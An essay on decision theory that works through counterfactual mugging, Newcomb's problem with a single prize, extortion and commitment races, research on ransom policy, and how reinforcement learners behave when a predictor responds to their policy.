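The bargain in *Counterfactual Mugging* offers $10,000 after heads to anyone who would hand over $100 after tails. Suppose the prize is only $60 and the predictor is perfect. A policy of paying is then worth

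0.5 × $60 − 0.5 × $100 = −$20.

If the agent has nobody else to consider, it should refuse under all four approaches. Policy theorists defend paying in the original case because the bet was good before the toss, but in this case the bet was bad even then.

Now suppose that if the predictor sees her pay, it becomes one percentage point more likely to make an offer to a stranger. The offer is the original mugging, which is worth $4,950 to someone whose policy is to pay, and the stranger is such a person. Let *w* be 1. The predictor can see a payment only after tails, so the policy of paying is worth

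−$20 + 0.5 × 0.01 × $4,950 = +$4.75.

If she judges the payment alone, once the coin has landed tails, it is worth

−$100 + 0.01 × $4,950 = −$50.50.

So she should now pay under UDT and FDT, but still refuse under CDT and EDT. The first figure averages over heads and tails, so it has to be doubled before the two can be compared. Doubling it gives $9.50, which is $60 more than −$50.50. The stranger's gain is the same in both calculations, so the whole difference comes from the $60 that the agent would have received after heads.

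In the desert, an observed response could change what she should do under CDT but not under UDT or FDT. Here, it could change what she should do under UDT or FDT but not under CDT. Observed responses therefore matter to policy theorists as well as causal theorists. The policy of paying breaks even at a *w* of about 0.81. Under CDT, she would need a *w* of 2.02, which means valuing a stranger's dollar at more than twice her own.

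The effect could also have been larger. At *w* = 1, she should pay under UDT and FDT if a seen payment raises the stranger's chance by more than about 0.8 percentage points, and under CDT if the increase is more than about two points. The theories give different answers only if the increase is between those figures.

Next, suppose the predictor decides about the stranger by its forecast of what the agent would do, and ignores whether she really pays. It makes the same forecast whichever way the coin lands, so the policy is worth

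−$20 + 0.01 × $4,950 = +$29.50.

Under CDT, she counts only the $100 she would lose, because the forecast is already in place. Under EDT, the value of paying is −$50.50, as before. The predictor asks everyone for money after tails, so she learns nothing about its forecast from the request, and paying would be evidence that the forecast was favourable. In the driver case, by contrast, she learned what he had predicted from being rescued. If a favourable forecast were worth three points to the stranger instead of one, paying would be worth $48.50 under EDT, unless she already knew what she would do. Under CDT, it would still be a $100 loss.

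FDT agrees with UDT here because its formula, unlike those of some theories of logical dependence, does not hold the coin fixed at tails. Arbital's *Updateless decision theories* contrasts updateless theories, whose followers pay the counterfactual mugger, with a form of timeless decision theory in which the agent updates on what she has seen. Updateless theories suit problems where her payoff depends on what she would do given any observation, while the updating version suits problems where it depends only on what she does given her actual observations. After tails, a follower of the updating version would ignore the $60 but still count the stranger's offer, because that offer depends on her output in the world she is in. She too gets −$50.50 and should refuse.

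### One prize for two people

In the desert and mugging cases, the choice that the policy theorists already favoured or nearly favoured also benefited later people. A predictor with a fixed budget can bring the agent's interests into conflict with those of later people.

Suppose the predictor in Newcomb's problem has only one $1,000,000 prize. If it forecasts that the agent will take just the opaque box, it puts the money there. Otherwise it saves the money for a later recipient, who is certain to get it. With a perfect predictor, an agent who takes one box gets $1,000,000 and the later recipient gets nothing. An agent who takes both gets $1,000 and the later recipient gets $1,000,000. Taking one box is therefore better under EDT, UDT and FDT when

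$1,000,000 > $1,000 + *w* × $1,000,000,

which means when *w* is below 0.999. With a predictor that is right 99% of the time, the threshold is still 0.999 to three decimal places.

At *w* = 1, all four approaches recommend taking both boxes. CDT recommends this because nothing she does now can move the money. Under the other three, taking one box corresponds to having the money in her own box, but that only transfers it from one person to another and wastes $1,000. If the $1,000 she left behind also went to the later recipient, nothing would be lost, and she would be indifferent at *w* = 1.

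Reaching that threshold requires near-total impartiality. Someone who valued a stranger's dollar at 99 cents should still take one box under EDT, UDT and FDT. Money the predictor saves must also be almost certain to reach another person. If it did so only nine times in ten, the later recipient would lose $900,000 on average when she took one box, and one box would still be better even if she cared about him as much as about herself.

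Yudkowsky and Soares argue that supporters of every theory would be glad to hear that a beloved daughter follows FDT, because she will get more of what she wants. In the ordinary version of Newcomb's problem, only the predictor loses money when she wins. If the predictor has a fixed budget, her prize leaves less for the next participant, whose parents would rather she followed CDT. In that case, we could learn who gets the prizes from a record of people who take one box leaving richer, but we could not conclude that their way of choosing creates more prizes.

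### When a later offer tips the balance

The same calculation lies behind all these cases. Let *M* be how much better off the agent herself is if she pays, compared with refusing, and let *B* be how much better off later recipients are, in dollars. Either can be negative, and her decision theory determines how she works them out. She should pay when

*M* + *w* × *B* > 0.

Later offers change her decision only if *M* and *B* have opposite signs and *w* × *B* is the larger of the two amounts, ignoring signs. The break-even *w* is the size of *M* divided by the size of *B*. (In the fixed-budget case, read "takes one box" for "pays".)

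The sign of *B* is easy to get wrong, because more offers are not always better. Suppose that seeing her pay makes the predictor more likely to offer the $60 bargain to other people who would also pay. Each of those offers is worth −$20 to the person who gets it, so an altruist would have another reason to refuse.

The closer the decision already was, the smaller *B* needs to be to change it. A tenth of a rescue changes what a traveller with a *w* of 0.02 should do under CDT, where she has only $1,000 at stake, but not under UDT, where she has nearly $1,000,000 at stake. In the poor-prize mugging, changing the decision takes a smaller *B* under UDT than under CDT, because she starts only $20 behind instead of $100.

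The route matters because some theories leave certain offers out of *B*, as CDT does with any offer that follows a forecast.

She must also work out *M* and *B* from the same standpoint. In the version where the predictor sees the payment, someone might add the −$20 from before the toss to the $49.50 that the stranger gains after tails. The total, $29.50, is $24.75 too high, because the predictor will see a payment only half the time.

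The table gives the resulting decisions for values of *w* from 0 to 1.

| Case | CDT | EDT | UDT and FDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hitchhiker, nobody else to come | Refuse | Refuse | Pay |
| Hitchhiker, ten later travellers judged by the driver's record | Pay if *w* > 0.01 | Pay if *w* > 0.01 | Pay |
| $60 mugging, no later offer | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
| $60 mugging, later offer follows the seen payment | Refuse | Refuse | Pay if *w* > 0.81 |
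| $60 mugging, later offer follows the forecast | Refuse | Refuse | Pay if *w* > 0.40 |
| Newcomb's problem with one prize to give | Take both boxes | Take one box if *w* < 0.999 | Take one box if *w* < 0.999 |

### Counting each offer once

Real predictors often make a forecast and then watch what happens. In the $60 mugging, an observed payment added $24.75 to the value of the policy, and a favourable forecast added $49.50. If the predictor uses both, adding these amounts to get $74.25 would count the same offer twice, since there is only one stranger and that stranger receives only one offer.

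Suppose the stranger's chance of an offer is 6% if the predictor takes the agent for a payer and 5% if it takes her for a refuser. After heads, the predictor has no payment to see, so the chance depends only on its forecast. After tails, it sees the payment it expected, so the chance stays at 6%. A policy of paying therefore gives the stranger a 6% chance whichever way the coin lands, and a policy of refusing gives him 5%. The difference of one percentage point is worth $49.50, half of which comes from heads and half from tails.

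When the forecast is unreliable, seeing the payment adds value because it lets the predictor correct its mistakes. If its forecasts were right only 80% of the time, a policy of paying would raise the stranger's chance by 0.6 points through the forecast alone, which is worth $29.70. If the predictor also used what it saw after tails, the average rise would be 0.8 points, worth $39.60. The observation would therefore add $9.90, much less than the $24.75 it would be worth on its own.

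When a follower of CDT has seen tails, her payment helps the stranger only if the predictor would react to an unexpected refusal by lowering his chance. If refusing would lower it from 6% to 5%, paying prevents that drop and is worth $49.50 to him. If the predictor would keep the same forecast whatever she did, paying is worth nothing to him.

The safest method is to work out each later recipient's total chance of an offer if the traveller pays and if she refuses, and then subtract. This also keeps her from counting a gain twice when a recipient reasons as she does. Suppose the driver decides about Pavel, who reasons exactly like her, by looking at both his face and the notebook entry on her. Either link between her choice and his rescue would be worth *w* × $980,000 on its own. Adding the two would give *w* × $1,960,000, but Pavel can be rescued only once, and his rescue is worth only *w*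 × $1,000,000 to her. Gains to different people do add up, so she may count Lena's rescue as well as Pavel's.

### Whether a selfish agent has a reason to help

If *w* is zero, *w* × *B* is also zero, however many people the later offers would save. Under UDT, a selfish traveller still pays the driver. Later travellers may benefit, but she would pay even if it harmed them. She also refuses the $60 mugging, whatever happens to the stranger.

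This can be surprising, because FDT is known for recommending cooperation. In *Good and Real*, Drescher (2006) treats the Prisoner's Dilemma as a paradox about self-interest and altruism that arguably reduces to Newcomb's problem, with the agent still self-interested. Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate the dilemma with an agent and her perfect psychological twin. They get $1,000,000 each if both cooperate and $1,000 each if both defect, while a lone defector gets $1,001,000 and leaves the other with nothing. Under FDT, a selfish agent cooperates because her twin will do the same, which leaves her $999,000 better off than if both defected.

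Suppose instead that the twin has no choice and receives whatever the agent's cooperation gives him. Cooperating then costs her $1,000 and brings her nothing, so if she is selfish she should keep the money. The next traveller in the desert is like this passive twin, even if he reasons just as she does.

Even when a selfish agent benefits from other people's cooperation, she may do better by not cooperating herself. In *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever* (2023), Wei Dai describes a population in which most people follow UDT or a similar theory, a few follow CDT, and nobody can tell which are which. They meet in random pairs to play a Prisoner's Dilemma once. With the twins' payoffs, 99 cooperators and one defector, the defector gets $1,001,000 and the cooperators average about $990,000, so the defector has no selfish reason to change theories. A traveller can't exploit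 the driver like this if he can read her face, but that protects only the driver. It still gives a selfish agent no reason to help the people who come after her.

A more ambitious argument starts from the idea that she might have been one of those people. The blog post *“Counterfactual mugging” a.k.a. “charity”* (2018) quotes the writer Scott Alexander's example of a poor person who approaches a rich one. Before God decided which of them would be rich, the poor person resolved that, if he were the rich one, he would give to the other if and only if he predicted that she would have given to him. Alexander thinks that people who would pay the counterfactual mugger might agree to give here too, and that this gets us most of the way to the philosopher John Rawls's veil of ignorance, behind which people choose principles without knowing what place in society they will have. He admits that this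 skips some complications, including whether the poor person can really predict anybody's thoughts and whether he made the resolution before they knew who was poor.

We can apply this to the $60 mugging with a seen payment. Suppose a selfish agent doesn't yet know whether she will be the person whom the predictor asks or the stranger who may benefit, and that whoever ends up in the other place will follow the same policy. If the two places are equally likely, paying is worth

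0.5 × (−$20) + 0.5 × $24.75 = about $2.38

to her, and she should favour it without caring about anyone else. The odds that she will turn out to be the stranger do the same job as *w*: she should favour paying if they are above about 0.81 to 1, which is the figure we found for an altruist.

However, our traveller has always known which traveller she is. To use this argument, she would have to set aside her identity as if it were something she had observed, like the coin. That is much more to set aside than the news of her arrival in town, and a selfish person has a good reason not to do it, because without her identity she can't know whose money to care about.

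### Where selfishness fits in a policy theory

Dai lists indexical values, which refer to "me" or "now", among the unsolved problems with UDT. People seem to have such values, and an agent who has them can come to disagree with her earlier self. UDT avoids the disagreement by assuming that she has none. Its formula requires a fixed value for each possible world as a whole, so a selfish agent has to specify in advance which person in each world matters.

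*Where do selfish values come from?* describes three ways for an agent to be selfish. The agent could value only her own perceptions, she could have a detailed and permanent description of herself built into her values, or she could start by caring about everyone and, with each observation, stop caring about anyone who hasn't made the same observation. An agent with a built-in description can pay the counterfactual mugger when the bet is good for the person it describes, and her *w* for everyone else stays at zero from any standpoint. Dai notes that people aren't born with such descriptions in their brains. Agents of the other two kinds refuse to pay the mugger, although beforehand they would have preferred to be agents who pay.

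The agent whose concern narrows has two ways to end this conflict. She could freeze her current values, which would leave her selfish for good. Or she could decide that letting observations change her values was a mistake and return to the values she started with, in which case she would care about everyone. Policy reasoning would then give her a reason to protect later recipients, but only because she had restored her original concern for them. Dai doesn't know which she should do.

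He gives a simpler example of the conflict in a comment on the same post. An egoist is about to be copied, and one copy will then choose between one unit of pleasure for itself and two units for the other copy. Before the copying, she hopes the copy that chooses will be generous, but if that copy is still an egoist, it will take the single unit. If she gives herself an even chance of being either copy, generosity is worth one unit to her on average and selfishness half a unit. She therefore has a selfish reason to become someone who will help the other copy, since she may turn out to be that copy, but no such reason to become someone who will help Lena or Pavel.

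### Altruists who judge some things in advance

An altruist still has to decide how to combine other people's gains. Armstrong (2011), in *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, shows that agents in the Sleeping Beauty problem and related puzzles should decide differently depending on whether they are selfish or altruistic towards each other. Suppose a coin toss puts one person in a room if it lands heads and two people in separate rooms if tails. Each is offered a ticket that pays $1 if the coin landed tails, and they will all decide alike. Someone who wants to maximize the total winnings should pay up to about 67 cents for a ticket, but someone who cares about the average winnings should pay only up to 50 cents.

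The difference also matters in the desert. So far we have added up the gains of all later travellers, so we valued a one-point rise in each of ten people's chances at *w* × $100,000. A traveller who cared about the average later traveller's gain would count only *w* × $10,000, and her break-even *w* under CDT would rise from 0.01 to 0.1.

Another proposal is for agents who are partly selfish and partly altruistic. The agent judges other people's gains from the standpoint she had before her observations, as a policy theorist would, but updates her concern for herself in the ordinary way. She can then ignore what she would have won in a world that didn't happen while still counting how her policy affects everyone else.

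The proposal needs a rule for weighing the two parts against each other. Take the $60 mugging where the later offer follows the forecast, and let *w* be 1. The stranger's gain, judged in advance, is $49.50. If the agent counts her own loss at the full $100, because she has seen tails, paying is worth −$50.50. If she leaves out the $60 but still gives the loss the weight of one half it had before the toss, paying is worth −$50 + $49.50, or −$0.50. She refuses either way, but if a favourable forecast raised the stranger's chance by 1.1 percentage points instead of 1, she should refuse on the first calculation and pay on the second.

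In the desert, the choice of rule hardly matters. Suppose the driver will treat one later traveller according to his notebook entry on our traveller. Once she is in town, she has already been rescued, so paying costs her about $1,000, but from the earlier standpoint a policy of paying is worth *w* × $980,000 for the other person's sake. With a *w* of 0.01, she should pay in town, and the driver, seeing this in her face, will probably take her there. But if her *w* were zero, judging other people's gains in advance would not lead her to pay, and he would probably leave her in the desert.

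## Threats, and what yielding does to the next target

Most of the later offers so far have been worth having, like a ride or a prize. A threat is an offer that people would rather not get. If someone pays an extortionist, he may conclude that extortion works and move on to the next person. Her own gain from yielding (*M*) is then positive, because she avoids the harm, but the gain to later recipients (*B*) is negative. (Blackmail, strictly speaking, is extortion by threatening to reveal a secret, but decision theorists often use the word for extortion of any kind.)

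### What makes a threat pay

Consider a man who goes from shop to shop demanding $10,000. If a shopkeeper refuses, he burns her stock, which is worth $30,000 to her. Each fire costs him $1,000 in petrol, accomplices and risk. If a share *q* of shopkeepers pay, his average profit per shop is

*q* × $10,000 − (1 − *q*) × $1,000.

This is positive when *q* is above 1/11, or about 9.1%, because one payment covers the cost of ten fires. In general, the break-even share is the cost of carrying out the threat divided by the sum of that cost and the demand. *Factors of extortion scenarios*, an essay on when threats are feasible, gives an example in which Alice can destroy Bob's $10,000 at a cost of $500 to herself, and demands $1,000 not to. By this formula, Alice would come out ahead on average only if more than a third of people like Bob paid.

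This assumes that the extortionist always carries out his threat. Once a shopkeeper has refused, setting the fire costs the extortionist $1,000 and earns him nothing, so if he follows CDT and this is his last shop, he shouldn't set it. *Factors of extortion scenarios* notes that targets might simply ignore threats from such a person, who can't commit to carrying them out, just as a selfish follower of CDT can't commit to paying the driver in the desert. But if other shopkeepers will hear about the fire, it makes his next threat more credible, much as an early price war could help Selten's company. Later targets therefore give the extortionist a reason to carry out his threat, and may also give the shopkeeper a reason to refuse.

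### When one answer reaches the next shop

Suppose the extortionist can't tell which shopkeepers will pay. He estimates the share of payers by Laplace's rule and visits another shop only if the estimate is above 1/11, or about 9.1%. Two of the 30 shops he has visited have paid, so his estimate is 3/32, or about 9.4%, and he visits a thirty-first.

If this shopkeeper refuses, his estimate falls to 3/33, or 1/11, and he gives up. If she pays, it rises to 4/33. Even if everyone after her refuses, he will burn the stock of eleven more shops before it falls back to 1/11. Paying saves her $20,000 and costs the others $330,000, so she should refuse if her *w* is above about 0.06.

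If three of the first 30 had paid, the next shop would get a visit whether or not she paid. Her payment would still matter later, because he would give up after 22 more refusals instead of 11. Her payment would make no difference only if he ran out of shops first, or if enough other people paid to keep him going anyway.

Paying could also hurt her later, since he may come back or tell his friends that she paid. Two further demands of $10,000 would cancel out the $20,000 she saved by paying the first. Under CDT, she should refuse only if the later losses her payment would cause, counting her own in full and other people's at *w*, come to more than $20,000. If he is leaving the country tonight and nobody will ever hear what she did, she should pay.

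### Refusing a threat that will never recur

Now suppose that the man will make only one threat in his life and chooses his target by reading people. He can tell with 99% accuracy whether this shopkeeper would pay, and he will walk in only if he thinks she would. Her expected loss is

- if her policy is to pay: 0.99 × $10,000 = $9,900
- if her policy is to refuse: 0.01 × $30,000 = $300.

Under UDT and FDT, she should refuse even if her *w* is zero, because he usually doesn't threaten people who would refuse. Refusing is the better policy as long as his predictions are right more than 75% of the time. Below that, he mistakenly threatens too many refusers.

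When he does make a mistake, she has to let $30,000 worth of stock burn rather than pay him $10,000. A follower of CDT or EDT with nobody else to consider would pay him, for the same reasons she would keep her $1,000 at the cash machine. *Factors of extortion scenarios* groups EDT with timeless decision theory as views on which someone might refuse because refusing makes the threat less likely. For EDT, that reason applies only if she decides before she knows whether he is coming.

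EDT's advice can change if the later targets resemble her. Suppose he will go on to read the faces of three more shopkeepers who reason exactly as she does. Each one's expected loss is $9,600 lower if they would all refuse than if they would all pay. Unless she already knows what she will do, refusing gives her evidence that they would refuse too, which is worth *w* × $28,800 to her. If her *w* is above about 0.69, that outweighs the $20,000 she would save by paying.

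| How the extortionist chooses targets | CDT | EDT | UDT and FDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads her face and makes one threat | Pay | Pay | Refuse |
| Reads each face, with three like-minded shopkeepers to come | Pay | Refuse if *w* > 0.69 | Refuse |
| Goes only by his record of two payers in 30 | Refuse if *w* > 0.06 | Refuse if *w* > 0.06 | Refuse if *w* > 0.06 |

All the theories agree in the last row, provided that none of the first 30 shopkeepers reasoned as she does. He would have come to her shop whatever kind of person she was, so a policy of refusing can't keep him away and can benefit only the people after her.

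### Yielding some of the time

A shopkeeper could also pay at random, but rarely enough that threatening her leaves the threatener worse off on average. Yudkowsky proposed a rule of this kind for the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide $10 and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. If an even split is fair and the first player offers $4, keeping $6, the second player should accept with a probability slightly below 5/6. The first player then expects slightly less than the $5 he would get by offering an even split. For the same reason, the second player should accept an offer of $1 with a probability slightly below 5/9. This rule still gets her something from most unfair offers, while ensuring that the first player does not gain by making them.

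The rule extends to threats. In the game of Chicken, two drivers speed towards each other. If neither swerves, they both get −100. If only one swerves, that driver gets −1 and the other gets 5. They could fairly toss a coin to decide who swerves, which would be worth 2 to each of them on average. If one driver instead commits himself to going straight, the other can swerve 97% of the time. He then expects

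0.97 × 5 + 0.03 × (−100) = 4.85 − 3 = 1.85,

which is less than the 2 he would have had from the coin. She could swerve slightly more often, but above about 97.14% his threat would begin to pay. Her own average is −3.97, compared with −1 if she always swerved and −100 if she never did.

The rule helps our shopkeeper much less. The extortionist would get nothing if he left her alone, so she has to pay less than one time in eleven to make threatening her unprofitable. If she pays 9% of the time, each threat loses him $10 on average, but it loses her $28,200. She can yield often and still deter him only if carrying out the threat would cost him a lot compared with what he stands to gain. If each fire cost him $100,000, she could pay nearly ten times in eleven.

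She would need to know his costs to work this out, and if she knows nothing about them, the proposal is that she should refuse. He also must not be able to predict her roll, or he would come only on the days when she was going to pay. And she has to abide by the result. A follower of CDT who rolled "refuse" would pay anyway, unless she had later losses to worry about.

Honest disagreements about what is fair also cause some deals to fail. A proposer who believes he deserves $6 of the $10 will lose the deal about one time in six.

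### A boulder doesn't care whether anyone swerves

A boulder rolling down a hill gives a motorist a choice between a small loss and a large one, as an extortionist does. She should swerve, because the boulder would be rolling toward her whether or not she was disposed to swerve. Swerving also does no harm to the next motorist, so *B* is zero. A policy of refusing threats has to make an exception for sources of harm like this, which don't depend on how people would respond to them.

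But the exception gives an extortionist a reason to make his threat as unresponsive as a boulder. He might send an assistant who has no authority to negotiate, much as some companies have complaints handled by staff who can't grant refunds. Or he might build a device that burns any shop whose owner doesn't pay, and then walk away. Nothing the shopkeeper does will change the device's rule. A defender of refusal can answer that the extortionist built the device only because he expected people to pay, so its existence still depends on their policies and they should treat it as a threat.

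That answer helps only if she knows where the device came from. Suppose that each year she has a 1% chance of facing a demand from someone who makes it regardless of how people respond, and a 3% chance of facing an identical demand from an extortionist with perfect foresight, who makes it only if he expects her to pay. Always paying costs an average of 0.04 × $10,000 = $400 a year, while always refusing costs 0.01 × $30,000 = $300. Refusing is better only if the second kind of demand would be more than twice as common as the first.

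In this example, the extortionist with foresight leaves a consistent refuser alone, so any demand she does receive is effectively a boulder, coming at her however she would respond. Paying each of these demands would be cheaper than refusing. But if she were willing to pay for that reason, the extortionist with foresight would predict it and start coming to her shop.

### Telling a threat from a trade

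If the driver in the desert had secretly drained the traveller's petrol tank before offering her a lift for $1,000, she would face the same choice as before, but he would be an extortionist. *Factors of extortion scenarios* says that extortion and ordinary bargaining have the same payoff structure, and that attempts to distinguish them rely on a vague idea of a default. Trade leaves both sides better off than the default, whereas an extortionist threatens to make someone worse off than the default unless she hands something over.

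The essay suggests that the default might be what a person would have done if he were pursuing only his own interests. By that test, a bank that will repossess a borrower's house if she stops paying her mortgage isn't extorting her, because it recovers its money by taking the house. A stranger who demands $1,000 to pull a drowning child out of a pond is harder to classify. He is offering a trade if he would otherwise have walked past, and extorting money if he would have saved the child anyway. People who want to make threats therefore have a reason to appear callous, so that their threats look like offers.

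Someone who cares about later recipients can partly avoid the question by asking what her answer would lead to. Stranded travellers benefit if her payment encourages an honest driver to cross the desert more often, but more people end up stranded if it encourages a man who drains petrol tanks. *Factors of extortion scenarios* similarly contrasts giving in to extortion, which invites more of it, with successful bargaining, which invites more trade. But she still has to know what the man she is dealing with would have done if nobody ever paid him.

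### Racing to commit first

The argument for refusing assumes that the extortionist responds to the shopkeeper's policy. He could instead commit to threatening everyone, whatever he predicts, and burning the stock of anyone who refuses. If she knows this, she loses less by paying, because refusing no longer keeps him away. Each of them therefore wants to make an irrevocable commitment before the other does. Daniel Kokotajlo calls this problem a commitment race. If both rush to commit without checking what the other has done, she loses $30,000 and he loses $1,000.

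Better prediction doesn't clearly help either side. *Factors of extortion scenarios* finds no obvious solution when two agents can simulate each other perfectly. The target might refuse, and the threatener might foresee this and give up. It is just as plausible that the threatener commits to carrying out the threat, and the target foresees this and pays. If only one of them can predict the other, the one who can't may have the advantage. An extortionist who predicts the shopkeeper perfectly will know that she has committed to refusing, but she can't see his commitments and so can't respond to them.

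An updateless shopkeeper could ignore how early or firmly an extortionist had committed himself, since he did it to influence people like her. But he could ignore her policy for the same reason, so something else has to favour one side. For instance, targets might agree to punish extortionists together. In the essay's example, Bob also has a button, which destroys $2,000 of Alice's money and $1,000 of his own. If he is sure to press it when she carries out her threat, her cost rises from $500 to $2,500, and the share of targets who must pay for her to break even rises from one third to five sevenths.

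An extortionist who thinks his decision is linked to other people's may have his own reason to stop, since he may expect to receive more threats if he threatens others. *Factors of extortion scenarios* adds that an updateless agent might refrain even when he knows he is the extortionist, because he could equally well have been the target. This depends on how closely his reasoning resembles that of other potential extortionists.

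### What followed when governments paid ransoms

Since 1973, the United States has had a public policy of making no concessions to terrorists who hold hostages, which supporters defend mainly as a deterrent. Brandt, George and Sandler (2016), in *Why concessions should not be made to terrorist kidnappers*, tested whether concessions led to more kidnappings. They compared three groups of countries, the last two of which overlap: the United States and the United Kingdom; the European Union without the United Kingdom; and ten countries whose governments reportedly pay ransoms, such as France, Germany and Italy.

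"Why Concessions Should Not Be Made to Terrorist Kidnappers" uses a Bayesian Poisson changepoint model, which treats the number of kidnappings in each period as random around an average rate and estimates when that rate changed. The paper estimates that kidnappers' successes in negotiation encouraged 64% to 87% more kidnappings from 2001 to 2013, depending on the group of countries, and 26% to 57% more from 1978 to 2013.

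Brian Jenkins's *Does the U.S. No-Concessions Policy Deter Kidnappings of Americans?* (2018) gives more figures from their paper. Between 2001 and 2013, kidnappers won concessions in 10.7% of American cases, 10.4% of British cases and 23.8% of cases involving the ten paying countries. The gap is narrower than the official policies suggest, partly because the American policy doesn't stop families, companies or other governments from paying. A kidnapper with the same gains and costs as our extortionist would still profit at a 10.7% success rate.

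By contrast, *To Pay Ransom or Not to Pay Ransom?* (2017), from the think tank New America, found no clear link between a country's ransom policy and the number of its citizens taken hostage. It covers 1,185 Westerners whom terrorists, militants and pirates had taken since 2001, including 225 Americans, 148 Italians, 143 French people and 137 Britons.

These totals are weak evidence against deterrence, because they don't account for how many people from each country were in dangerous places. Brandt and colleagues partly avoid this problem by looking at changes over time, but other things changed too. Jenkins points out that al-Qaeda's kidnappers were active in former French North Africa, where Europeans were easier to capture than Americans. He thinks reconciling the two sets of findings will take more detailed work.

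Jenkins also describes earlier cases that don't clearly support either side. Brazil released 15 prisoners in exchange for the American ambassador in 1969, and within about 15 months guerrillas had obtained the release of 40 more for the German ambassador and 70 for the Swiss one. Uruguay refused to negotiate, and kidnappings continued there too. In Argentina, the government's refusal seems to have diverted guerrillas to company executives, whose employers paid. A refusal protects later targets only if the threatener gives up rather than switching to other people. Jenkins thinks that catching kidnappers and breaking up their organisations reduces kidnapping more than any policy on concessions. In our example, that would correspond to making extortion harder and riskier.

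Some later research examines whether ransoms lead to more attacks, rather than more kidnappings. According to Insight Threat Intel's *How Much Bang for the Buck?*, a 2025 study by Tim Lohse and Andreas Nyga compared attacks by two jihadist groups in West Africa between 2017 and 2023. They found a short-term increase in the number or intensity of attacks after two ransom payments to one of the groups, but had too few cases to generalise. An earlier review by Jessica Davis and Alex Wilner, whose abstract Insight Threat Intel reproduces, found no consistent relationship in three case studies. The political science site Good Authority mentions a study suggesting that private ransoms may have encouraged jihadist groups to kidnap more Westerners.

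### How far kidnappers resemble predictors

The extortionist who reads faces predicts how each target will respond and leaves likely refusers alone. Jenkins gives several reasons to doubt that kidnappers do this. They may not know a government's policy. They may not believe it, especially since the Reagan administration secretly sold arms to Iran in the 1980s to get hostages released. Or they may not care, because they expect a family or an employer to pay. Of the 356 kidnappings of Americans between 1970 and 2016 in one database, 118 were by unknown perpetrators, and Jenkins thinks most of these were criminal gangs after cash.

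Kidnappers may also gain from a refusal. Killing a hostage can bring a group publicity and recruits. If the group values these more than what it loses by the killing, it gains overall from carrying out the threat, and making the threat can be worthwhile even if nobody ever yields.

Jenkins describes a 2015 study by Seth Loertscher and Daniel Milton, which found that nationality seemed to affect what happened to hostages but not who was taken. According to New America, jihadist groups freed 81% of hostages from European Union countries other than the United Kingdom, but only 33% of British and 25% of American hostages. Jenkins thinks hostility towards the United States explains part of this difference. But if kidnappers take whoever is within reach and consider ransom policy only afterwards, a country that refuses to pay gets fewer of its hostages back without reducing the threats it faces.

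That weakens the case for refusing an isolated kidnapper under UDT and FDT, but it doesn't remove the observed response. A group that has just collected a ransom has learned that kidnapping pays, even if it can't choose the nationality of its next hostage. A government that followed CDT could refuse for that reason alone, if it expected the harm to later hostages to outweigh the danger to the present one.

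## What simulated and trained agents learn from responsive predictors

The travellers and shopkeepers in the earlier examples reasoned from what they knew about how their predictor worked. An agent could instead start without that knowledge, try different acts and see which work best. Many AI systems learn this way, so researchers can test whether they learn from experience to allow for a predictor's response. The results indicate which links between a choice and later offers an agent could discover for itself. They can't settle which theory is right, because a learning method can reliably lead an agent to a bad choice.

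### When the world responds to a policy

Suppose a company wants to know whether its self-driving cars should drive carefully or aggressively. Each car picks a style at random every morning, and other drivers can't tell which it has picked. The careful days go better, because the drop in accidents outweighs the longer journeys. But if the company makes every car careful, other drivers will find out that these cars give way and start cutting them off. Each car's caution makes the roads a little worse for passengers in the company's other cars, and the company could not have learned this from the experiment.

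Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, use this example to introduce a formal model. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns from rewards. Researchers usually assume that the reward and the next situation depend only on the present situation and the agent's act. Bell and colleagues let both depend on the agent's policy as well. A Newcomblike decision process consists of

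⟨*S*, *A*, *T*, *R*, γ⟩,

where *S* is a set of situations and *A* a set of acts. *T*(*s*, *a*, π) gives the next situation and *R*(*s*, *a*, *s*′, π) gives the reward. The discount factor γ, which is at least 0 and below 1, sets how much later rewards count. The policy π gives the probability that the agent takes each act in each situation.

Their version of Newcomb's problem has smaller prizes. The transparent box holds 5 and the opaque box holds either 10 or nothing. If the agent takes one box with probability *p*, the predictor fills the opaque box with probability *p*. One box then pays 10*p* on average and two boxes pay 10*p* + 5, so the policy as a whole earns

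*p* × 10*p* + (1 − *p*) × (10*p* + 5) = 5 + 5*p*.

The best policy is always to take one box, which earns 10. But taking both boxes earns 5 more than taking one, whatever *p* is.

Bell and colleagues study value-based learners, which estimate how much each act is worth and come to favour the act with the highest estimate. Suppose such a learner takes one box 90% of the time. Over many rounds it averages 9 from one box and 14 from two, so it starts taking both boxes more often. The predictor then fills the opaque box less often. Both estimates fall, but the estimate for two boxes stays 5 higher. The learner ends up taking both boxes and earning 5 a round, down from 9.5.

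The paper proves more generally that if a value-based learner settles on a policy, that policy must be strongly ratifiable in the situations the learner keeps meeting. A policy is strongly ratifiable if every act it takes is among the best available, given that the agent is following that policy. The proof assumes that the learner comes to choose the acts with the highest estimated values, and that those estimates become accurate for the policy it settles on. If the policy included a worse act, the learner would eventually estimate that act's value as lower and shift away from it. In the paper's Newcomb problem, the only strongly ratifiable policy is always to take both boxes.

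This result need not hold for a learner that stops experimenting. If the learner always takes one box and never tries two again, it gets no evidence that taking two would pay more. It then has to meet only a weaker condition, that all the acts it does take are equally good. Any policy of always taking the same act meets this condition.

Some learners never settle on a policy. The paper's version of Death in Damascus has no mountain to climb, and Death goes to each city with the same probability as the agent. Escaping him is worth 10. The best policy, and the only strongly ratifiable one, is to choose between the cities evenly at random. But a common type of learner takes whichever act currently looks best nearly every time and tries the others only occasionally. It never mixes evenly, so it can't settle on the best policy or any other.

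Learners that shift their probabilities more gradually do better. In simulations of an uneven version of the problem, they usually found the best mix if they reduced their experimenting slowly enough. However, Bell and colleagues constructed a problem with three acts in which even these learners almost certainly never settle. That problem also has a strongly ratifiable policy, but learning pushes them away from it whenever they come close. In simulated games of rock-paper-scissors, the opponent chose with the same probabilities as the learner, and the penalty for losing was ten times the reward for winning. Some learners cycled through the three moves in longer and longer runs.

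Philosophers disagree about whether a rational choice has to be ratifiable, and these proofs don't help them decide. The learner that takes both boxes has arrived at the choice CDT recommends, but it earns half of what it could have.

### Why other learners come to take one box

Some researchers have claimed that almost any reasonable reinforcement learner will learn to take one box if Newcomb's problem is repeated, but will fail in counterfactual mugging. Bell and colleagues proved a seemingly opposite result, but about a different predictor.

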